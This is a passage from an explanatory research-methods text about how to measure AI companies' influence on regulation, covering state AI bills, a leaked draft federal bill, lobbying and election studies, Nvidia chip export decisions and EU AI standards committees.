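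That is a substantial success for the companies, but they had a strong argument that didn't depend on their political power. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and some governments wanted a delay too. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images, so a single score for the whole amendment would combine a looser timetable with a new ban.

### Following state bills from version to version

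California's SB 1047 is one of the clearest cases of a company asking for specific changes and getting them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if it were amended, including by dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed that power. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

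OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic gained a lot if a researcher treats the August text as the outcome, but if the outcome is the veto, OpenAI got what it wanted and Anthropic's amendments did not change the law.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December.

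| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

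Comparing SB 53 with its own earlier drafts would show some weakening. For example, legislators removed a July 2025 version's requirement for outside audits from 2030. But this comparison would miss the largest change between the two California bills, which is that SB 53 never included the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. Wiener may have left the ban out because of the veto. He may also have been following an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, which had recommended a focus on transparency.

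New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it, which makes the comparison simpler. Companies that wanted a weaker law made gains on the release ban and the fines but not on the reporting deadline. Governor Hochul's changes brought the law closer to California's SB 53, and much of the new wording matches that statute. Tracing the text would lead back to SB 53, so a company that had endorsed the California law could appear to have written New York's too. President Trump had also just signed his executive order against state AI laws, which gave Hochul another reason to compromise.

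### Anthropic's draft bill as a dated text

A leak in October 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to record what a company wanted before Congress had decided. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it had been advocating the same proposals since June.

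The draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

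Anthropic often calls for more regulation, but that doesn't make its draft bill strict. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

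Some parts of the draft bill would be much better evidence of copying than others. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of the bill's thresholds.

| Provision in Anthropic's draft | Similar provision in an earlier law | Value as a sign of copying |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 | Low |
| $500 million revenue test | SB 53 | Low |
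| Threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations | EU AI Act | Low |
| Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | RAISE Act has the same deadline, but for developers | Medium |
| Courts may halt a model for 45 days | None in SB 53 or the RAISE Act | High |

Tracing a bill's wording to a company requires comparing dates as well as text. The leaked file was last edited on September 29, so it cannot have shaped the text of the FRONTIER Act, though Anthropic's June proposals might have. If a bill written before October 16 shares unusual passages with the draft, those passages probably came from Anthropic or from somebody who had seen the draft. After that date anyone could copy the draft from Politico's website, so a match in a later bill would be weaker evidence of direct contact.

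The draft may not show Anthropic's ideal point, since a company may ask only for what it expects Congress to accept. The reversion point is not zero strictness, because California and New York would keep their own rules if there were no federal law. A federal bill could therefore look like a gain for safety campaigners compared with having no AI rules at all, but a loss compared with the state laws it would override.

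Anthropic has since said it will change the draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were angry about how hard it would be under the draft to stop a dangerous model. Researchers should keep both versions so they can measure how far Anthropic moved towards its critics. If a later bill contains a passage that appears only in the leaked version, its drafters probably worked from that version.

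## Can research show that money or access changed an outcome?

Comparing a law with a company's request doesn't show what officials would have done without the company's money or contacts. Studies of other industries have produced a few credible estimates of this. They suggest that being a donor makes it easier to meet senior people and that lobbyists' personal contacts are worth a lot to clients, but they find much smaller effects on laws.

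### Why money and success go together

Suppose a company gives money to 50 legislators who already agree with it and nothing to 50 who don't. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second vote its way, the donations look effective, even if every legislator would have voted the same way without them. The economist Jörg Spenkuch discussed a real example in an interview with Kellogg Insight (2017). Energy companies had given nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign, and some people saw a later decision that favoured the companies as repayment. But Trump had supported the industry since the start of his candidacy, and Spenkuch pointed out that we don't know what he would have done without the donations.

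Companies' money looks more effective than it is when they join fights they expect to win, and less effective than it is when they spend the most on fights they are losing. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) cites a 2003 review that found more than three-quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or contradicted the idea that it buys influence.

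### Do donors get better meetings?

Kalla and Broockman got around these problems with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. All of these supporters had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, one office chosen at random received an email describing the visitors as donors, and the other two received the same email, except that it called them constituents.

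| Most senior person the visitors met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

On Dahl's measure, the word "donors" raised the probability of meeting a member of Congress or chief of staff by about 0.10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it is based on only eight meetings in one group and three in the other, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The label therefore seems to have affected who came to the meeting more than whether the office agreed to one.

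The experiment changed what offices knew about the visitors, not whether anybody had donated. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill. A more serious limit is that the experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on laws. Only nine of the legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

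A trade association could run a similar test on AI bills, though few associations would have much reason to publish the result. It would choose at random which undecided offices its lobbyists visit first, then compare how many members of each group sign on.

### What is a political contact worth?

Clients who hire former officials as lobbyists pay for both their expertise and their personal contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact but still knows just as much about policy. The revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24% after the senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

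The drop is sudden, which makes other explanations, such as a gradual loss of skill, less likely. But revenue measures what clients will pay, and clients may be wrong about what they are getting. They could also be paying for information about the senator's plans without changing those plans. The result is therefore good evidence that clients value access but only indirect evidence that it changes policy.

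The same method would work for AI companies. A researcher could list their lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress, then check which lobbyists lose AI clients after those members leave in January 2027. Lobbying reports already contain most of the necessary data.

### Do companies gain when their candidate wins?

If politicians reward their donors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it has funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. According to their Cato Institute research brief, they looked for very close races in which a company had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides who wins such a race, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidate barely lost.

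Share prices moved by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The researchers also studied Senate campaigns in which betting odds shifted before election day, and again found little sign of a benefit. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value.

An effect within that upper limit could still be worth a lot to a very large company. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.3% is $3 billion, far more than any company gives to one candidate. The design also measures only the value of getting one more funded candidate elected. If both candidates would have treated the company well in the hope of future donations, the result of the race would make no difference to its share price, however much influence its money had. The method also relies on share prices, so it can't cover private companies.

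Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method but got a different result. In close special elections, which fill vacant seats, companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their equity value. Special elections are rare, so a few unusual races could strongly affect this result. The larger study is probably a better guide to the effect of the average donation, but it doesn't rule out big gains from backing a few politicians.

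### How far does lobbying change a law's chances?

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated the effect on laws more directly. She identified 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. She then built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend for or against each policy. The chance that a policy becomes law is

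P = (π + β₁F) / (1 + β₁F + β₂A)

Here π is the chance without lobbying, while F and A measure spending for and against the policy. To calculate F and A, Kang raises each coalition's spending in dollars to the power of 0.29, so each extra dollar has less effect than the one before. She estimates β₁ at about 0.0000067 and β₂ at about 0.00016.

With these numbers, a coalition that spends $3 million supporting a policy that would otherwise have no chance of passing raises the policy's chance by 0.05 percentage points. Spending the same amount against a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass lowers its chance by 1.2 points. Across the policies that at least one coalition lobbied on, the average effect of the spending was about 0.05 points, or 0.0005 on Dahl's scale.

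Kang estimates that lobbying still earned average returns of between 137% and 152%, and that an average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. High returns don't prove that lobbying often changes laws, because even a small increase in the chance of a valuable policy can be worth more than the lobbying costs. For example, if a hypothetical company spends $200,000 to raise the chance of a $1 billion subsidy by 0.05 percentage points, its expected gain is $500,000, which is a return of 150%.

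The main doubt is that lobbying reports don't show how much a coalition spent on each policy. Kang infers these amounts by assuming that coalitions spend until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. If coalitions misjudge their chances, the estimates will be wrong. Her model also predicts that 5.4% of the policies on which no coalition lobbied would become law, but none did. Still, her estimates of what policies are worth look reasonable. For renewable energy, her estimates for directly relevant policies average $770 million, close to the average of $736 million that Congress authorised in 27 spending policies, most of them for renewables.

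Kang's method of tracking policies instead of bills would be useful for studying AI policy. Of the 440 failed bills in her data, 87 contained a policy that later became law in another bill. For example, an extension of a solar tax credit failed in an energy bill but passed in the 2008 bank rescue. Proposals to override state AI laws have likewise moved between a budget bill, a defence bill and a standalone bill.

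### Why the richer side often loses

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington over four years and compared the resources of the organisations involved with the results. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. On a given issue, the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time.

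They offer several explanations. A proposal has to survive committees, votes in two chambers and a possible veto, while its opponents need to stop it only once. In 2000, for example, telephone companies nearly secured the repeal of a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The companies had money, support from consumer groups and no organised opposition, and only two members of the House voted against repeal. The bill still ran out of time in the Senate, and when Congress returned to it, the budget surplus had disappeared.

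Rich and poor organisations also often work together. If a large company and a small charity are on the same side, they win or lose together, so their wealth can't predict which of them succeeds. When one side makes progress, its opponents usually bring in allies of their own. Existing law may already favour the rich because of earlier victories, and a wealthy group that only wants to keep what it has doesn't need to change the law.

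This helps explain how donors can get better access while money has little measurable effect on laws. On prominent issues, each side can usually be heard, and their efforts partly cancel out. But we shouldn't put too much weight on cancellation, because in Kang's data it removed only about 20% of the effect of lobbying when both sides lobbied, and the effect was small even when only one side did.

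Average influence can also be small when a few effects are large. Suppose a company lobbies on 100 provisions and has no influence over 95 of them, but raises its chance of success by 40 percentage points on five obscure ones. Its average influence is only 2 percentage points, although those five could be worth more to it than the other 95 combined. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 98-issue study, write that business can be effective when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents lack the resources to contest every issue.

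It is plausible that lobbying works better on technical clauses that the public doesn't notice, but none of these studies demonstrates it. Kang's largest estimated effect was only about 0.4 percentage points. However, she assumes that a dollar of support works the same way on every policy, so her estimates couldn't show whether lobbying was unusually effective on a particular technical clause. To test the idea on AI bills, researchers would need to separate clauses that drew public opposition from those that nobody outside the industry noticed.

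### Did AI money change the 2026 elections?

The two main AI networks, Public First and Leading the Future, opposed each other most directly in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Public First supported Alex Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher, according to Stan. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network may only have replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

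We can't tell from the result what either network's money achieved. Bores might have lost anyway, or he might have won if Leading the Future had stayed out. The two campaigns may also have moved many votes in opposite directions.

The networks' wider records look good or bad depending on which races we count.

| Races counted | Result |
|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, June | Win for Leading the Future, loss for Public First |
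| South Carolina's Senate race, November | Loss for Leading the Future, which spent $4.8 million |
| Closest November races | Most Republicans whom either network backed lost |
| Primaries for 88 seats, with AI and cryptocurrency money combined | Donors achieved their goal in 80 seats |

The last row, from White in *Election results*, works out to a success rate of 91%. But only 72% of the money in those primaries was spent on the winning side, because some of the defeats were expensive. The row also includes cryptocurrency groups, so it isn't a win rate for either AI network.

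A high win rate would prove little in any case. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Suppose a network backs 36 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and four who have a 50% chance. We would expect it to win about 37 of the 40 races, or 93%, even if its money had no effect at all. A better measure is

extra wins = actual wins − sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the money

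Forecasts from before a network's first payment could supply those chances. In a primary, where polls are scarce, the estimates would be rough.

Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Public First described November's results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans did badly in general. Zimmermann's *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) suggests that voters were rejecting Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026) notes that Republican-aligned outside groups outspent liberal ones by $360 million and still lost several expensive Senate races. A network that backed Republicans in close races would probably have had a poor record however much it spent.

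AI money may even have hurt some candidates. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". On the night of that election, voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The network's support may have lost Graham votes, but one race can't show whether it did.

To estimate the average effect, a researcher could match each candidate who received support with similar candidates who didn't. They should belong to the same party, run in districts with similar past results and have had similar poll numbers before the spending began. The researcher would then compare their share of the vote. If vote shares typically differ from expectations by five percentage points, detecting a two-point effect with 80% power takes

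n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² = 98

candidates in each group. AI super PACs spent money in only 68 seats, some of which had no serious contest, so one election is unlikely to be enough.

Policy depends on how the winners vote. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, but researchers can already record what each winner said about AI before the money arrived. They could later compare changes in those positions with changes among similar members who received no support. Simply comparing the two groups' votes would be misleading because the networks chose candidates who already agreed with them.

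Even the better comparison could miss an important effect. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even though no network has spent money in their district. Kalla and Broockman warn of the same problem with donations. If politicians respond to money that might later be given to them or spent against them, comparing those who received money with those who didn't will underestimate its influence.

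### Why did the US let Nvidia sell more chips to China?

When a decision is too unusual to compare with others, researchers can use process tracing, in which they work out what evidence they would expect to find under each rival explanation and then look for it. The US government's decisions on Nvidia's chip exports to China are a good test case, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had exceptional access to President Trump and publicly argued for more sales.

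| Date | US decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits | Loss |
| July 2025 | Promised to grant H20 licences | Win |
| August 2025 | Began to issue licences in return for 15% of revenue | Partial win |
| November 2025 | Kept Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chips, off the Chinese market | Loss |
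| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut | Partial win |
| January 2026 | Set formal conditions for H200 sales, including a cap on volume | Partial win |

The looser policy has at least three possible explanations. Huang may have persuaded Trump, the government may have traded the chips for something it wanted from China, or it may have wanted the revenue. These explanations can overlap. For example, Huang might have persuaded officials that they would lose little by trading the chips.

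How much a piece of evidence helps depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Formally,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if persuasion mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Huang met Trump a few days before Nvidia announced the July decision. Suppose the chance of such a meeting was 90% if persuasion mattered and 60% if it didn't, since Huang met officials so often. With these invented figures, the meeting should raise the odds that persuasion mattered by only half. An internal memo recording that Trump changed his mind because of Huang's argument would be much stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely to exist if persuasion hadn't mattered.

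The April decision shows the risk of treating access as evidence of influence. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had dropped plans to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that reportedly cost $1 million a head. Nvidia later disclosed that, also on April 9, the government had told it that it would need licences. A researcher who relied only on the NPR report would have recorded a clear victory for Nvidia.

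The timing also counts against revenue as the cause of the July decision, because the government's 15% share emerged only in August. This argument would fail if officials had privately discussed a payment earlier. The sums were also modest: Nvidia expected that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in a quarter, so the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Revenue is a more plausible cause of the December decision, because Trump announced the permission and the 25% share together.

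Diplomacy is a stronger rival explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of a deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China. Earlier that month, the US had also lifted restrictions on chip-design software under the same truce, which suggests it was willing to trade technology controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. China also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 soon after the US allowed sales, which is odd if the chip was a valuable concession. This is only weak evidence against the diplomatic explanation, though, because China may have wanted the option to buy the chip without depending on it.

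Officials defended the July decision by arguing, as Huang had for months, that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers using American technology. This is consistent with Huang having persuaded them. However, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument and may have already believed it. A researcher would need to know what Sacks and Trump thought before they heard the argument from Nvidia.

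Nvidia's competitor AMD got permission to sell its own restricted chip on the same 15% terms, although its chief executive had a much less visible relationship with Trump. This is some evidence that the decision was not purely a favour to Huang. But officials may have settled the policy with Nvidia and then applied it to AMD for consistency.

The clearest evidence of influence concerns the price. Trump said in August that he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. If this is accurate, Huang saved Nvidia five percentage points, but Trump's account is much weaker evidence of whether he would have allowed the sales anyway.

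Huang's influence also had limits. He wanted to sell a version of Blackwell in China, and Trump had suggested he might raise the subject with President Xi Jinping in October. Several senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, opposed the idea, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and Trump did not allow the sale. Anthropic, which had campaigned for tight chip controls, got the result it wanted on Blackwell but not on the H20 or H200.

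In December Trump approved sales of the H200, five days after another meeting with Huang. Bloomberg reported that officials had concluded that the Chinese company Huawei already had comparable systems, so the sales carried less risk. Officials could have reached that conclusion independently, or it could have come from Nvidia, which had long argued that Huawei was catching up.

Four kinds of record would help to separate the explanations:

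- Lists of what US negotiators offered China in May and June 2025. If the H20 was on them, the government was willing to trade it before Huang's July meeting.
- Drafts of the licensing decisions from before and after each meeting with Huang, which would show whether officials changed course.
- Revenue estimates from before the decisions. If nobody had calculated the receipts, money was probably not the main motive.
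- The sources behind the government's assessment of Huawei, which would reveal whether officials relied on Nvidia's figures.

On the public evidence, Huang probably raised the chance of both the H20 and the H200 decisions, but the size of his effect is unknown. The case that he persuaded the government is stronger for the H200 decision in December than for the H20 decision in July, because by December China had shown little interest in buying the H20 and the two governments had already agreed a truce that did not include Blackwell. Evidence of even one offer from American negotiators that included the H200 and was dated before December 3 would change that judgement considerably.

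## How can industry influence over AI standards be measured?

Committees that write technical standards make many of the detailed choices in AI regulation, and companies supply many of their members. In principle, researchers could measure influence more precisely in these committees than in a legislature, because the committees work through numbered drafts and written comments. But the European committee on AI does not make most of those documents public.

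### How a standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to keep the remaining risk "acceptable" and to use sufficiently representative data. It leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how a company should judge its data. To fill these gaps, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European Commission requests from private standards bodies. In May 2023, the Commission requested these standards from two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

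Once the committee finishes a draft, the public can comment and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

A company may show compliance without following the standard. But European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following it can be the only way in practice. She also cited a 2024 court ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

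One draft standard might require sellers of hiring software to keep error rates for men and women within five percentage points of each other, while another might only require them to write down how they considered bias. Both could fit the Act's wording, but the second would be much cheaper for sellers and might give applicants much less protection.

The European Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said seven of its officials were following JTC 21's work as observers, and that it had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found several problems. It had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. Researchers should judge influence by the text the Commission finally cites, since a company's success in committee may not last.

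### What researchers can count

Companies can influence a standard at five steps.

| Step | What to count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Each employer's share of members | Members who rarely take part |
| Editing | Drafts edited by each employer's staff | Editors who only record what others agreed |
| Contributions | Changes proposed by each organisation | Proposals made through allies |
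| Comments | Share of each organisation's comments accepted | Organisations that ask only for what they expect to get |
| Defaults | Text taken from older documents, and who wrote those | Text that everybody would have chosen anyway |

Studies of telecom standards have much better records to draw on. 3GPP, the group that writes the standards for mobile networks, publishes the proposals it receives, the companies that submitted them and the committee's decisions. Formal requests to change a specification are also categorized, for example as a new feature, a functional change or an editorial correction.

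The categories matter because companies can inflate a simple count of accepted changes with editorial ones. Suppose company A proposes 200 changes and gets 150 accepted, while company B proposes 20 and gets 10 accepted. If 140 of A's accepted changes are editorial, and the other 10 and all of B's change what products must do, each company has made ten substantive changes. Researchers should count only substantive changes and divide the credit when several companies submit a proposal together, though the count will still measure preference attainment rather than influence.

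The economist Timothy Simcoe came closer to showing cause and effect in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force from 1993 to 2003. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was, then compared documents intended as standards with documents that only gave information. As commercial participation grew, the standards took longer to agree on relative to the informational documents.

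JTC 21 produces both standards and non-binding technical reports. If companies fight much harder over a draft standard than over a report on the same subject, the standard's legal effect is a likely reason.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the members of JTC 21, their AI standards committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned JTC 21, then adding those whom others had described as members in posts or conference profiles.

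| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The study's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. Corporations alone fall well short of a majority, so the majority depends on counting consultants as industry. That may be right, since insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. But consultants don't have to name their clients, and some may work for small firms or public authorities.

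The European Commission has given two different accounts of who participates. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants and put the membership at more than 200. In 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

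A change in membership could explain the difference, but so could the definition of "independent". If the 24 consultants count as independent, 62% of Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample falls outside industry. The Commission didn't say how many members answered the questionnaire, and the results are on a closed platform.

The true share could be quite far from either figure. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members and all 143 people were among them, corporations and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants sell their expertise, so they have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat. That is a reason to expect bias in who lists the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no such reason.

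CEN and CENELEC did not address the count in their statement to the Ombudsman's inquiry. They described their confidentiality rules and said they had told the public more about this work than usual, for example through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

Industry could also hold a majority without the largest AI companies holding one. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter, about 13 people or 9% of the sample, for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. The study doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting former employees would raise IBM's total from four to ten, but someone who has left IBM may no longer share its aims.

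### Who votes, and who writes?

In JTC 21, national delegations vote rather than individual members, and each delegation takes its position from a "mirror" committee at home. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, while a small company can usually afford to join only one.

Industry holds a majority in the few countries that publish their membership. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In the UK, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In France, over half came from industry and 4% from civil society.

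Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Delegation leaders have to present the position their national committee agreed, so this doesn't give Microsoft three votes, but it may help the company shape those positions beforehand. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. A useful measure would therefore be the number of national committees on which each company has staff or paid consultants.

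Headcounts also give equal weight to active and inactive members. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Suppose a committee has 50 members, five of whom write the standards. If one company employs three of those writers and no other members, it has 6% of the members but 60% of the writers.

Other interests hold some of the important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. James Davenport of the University of Bath leads the group on data and bias. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asks for more input and help with measures of bias. A company could gain influence over such a draft simply by having an expert with time to help.

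Consumer, environmental and trade union groups can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards. One specialist from a large company may have more time for a single AI standard than the confederation can fund, but a headcount would give that specialist and a confederation representative equal weight.

### When existing practice becomes the default

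Committees usually build on existing documents. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the trade union confederation ETUC, listed 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025. Most came from the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI is SC 42.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice president at Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. It also found that seven of the international standards JTC 21 was drawing on had a named editor, and that six of those editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. There are no recent figures for SC 42's whole membership.

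More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Across all subjects, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct copies of international standards, so this overlap isn't unusual. Borrowing is evidence of influence only if a company shaped the original and the committee would otherwise have chosen something else.

The best-documented dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and JTC 21's work on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management under the AI Act. But it deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers.

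JTC 21 agreed to review ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and keep only what fitted. The European Commission also judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The companies that wanted JTC 21 to adopt it whole therefore did not get their way, although Microsoft's editor still worked on the replacement.

The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and companies later cited the missing standards when they asked for the Act itself to be postponed. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that the delay may have been deliberate. Suspicion from the other side of the dispute is weak evidence of intent, because a real disagreement over the meaning of "risk" would also have taken time to settle.

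### What could researchers learn from NIST?

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a better test of whose comments succeed. NIST published two drafts in 2022, posted the comments it received, and released the final version in January 2023. Researchers could score how fully the next version met each request and compare companies' success with that of universities and campaign groups.

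The framework is voluntary, but states can give it legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, offered a defence to companies that followed either the framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that shaped either document could have influenced Colorado's law without lobbying there.

NIST also published the member list of an AI safety consortium it set up in 2024 with more than 200 organisations. The list shows who had access but can't show whose advice NIST took.

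### What happened to the EU's code of practice?

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice until harmonised standards exist. Independent chairs, most of them academics, led the drafting. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

| Commitment | First draft | Final code | Change |
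|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | Off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights | Weaker |
| Training data obtained from others | Copyright checks before signing a contract | No specific measure | Weaker |
| Reporting serious incidents | No fixed deadlines | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger |

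Birhane and colleagues write, citing another source, that drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft did move discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. But "at each stage" overstates the pattern, because the deadlines for reporting incidents became stricter, and the final code restored some of the protection after several members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission.

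Companies got only some of the changes they requested. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to the draft code's copyright duties and to outside risk assessments. The final code dropped the checks on third-party data but kept outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

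It is harder to say who caused each change. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory says other groups did not attend. The group's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies weakened the rules. But the Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models. Much simpler systems also discriminate, so the chairs had a legal reason to drop discrimination.

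The Commission presented the third draft as a simpler version that took account of feedback. Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, had defended the first draft as a set of "basic rules" for developers based mostly outside Europe. Neither statement links a particular change to the person who asked for it.

Because the code was voluntary, developers could also threaten not to sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The drafters may have softened some measures without any specific request, so that other companies would sign. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 into, among other things, how the Commission decided whether to give the code general validity across the EU. General validity would weaken the threat, because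 refusing to sign would no longer keep a company outside the code.

### Which records would have to be opened?

To repeat the telecom studies for European AI standards, researchers would need:

- the members of each working group, with their employers and, for consultants, the clients paying for the work;
- attendance lists and minutes;
- dated drafts, with the names of their editors;
- every comment on a draft, who first proposed it and how the committee responded;
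- for the code of practice, the written comments on each draft and notes from the developers' workshops.

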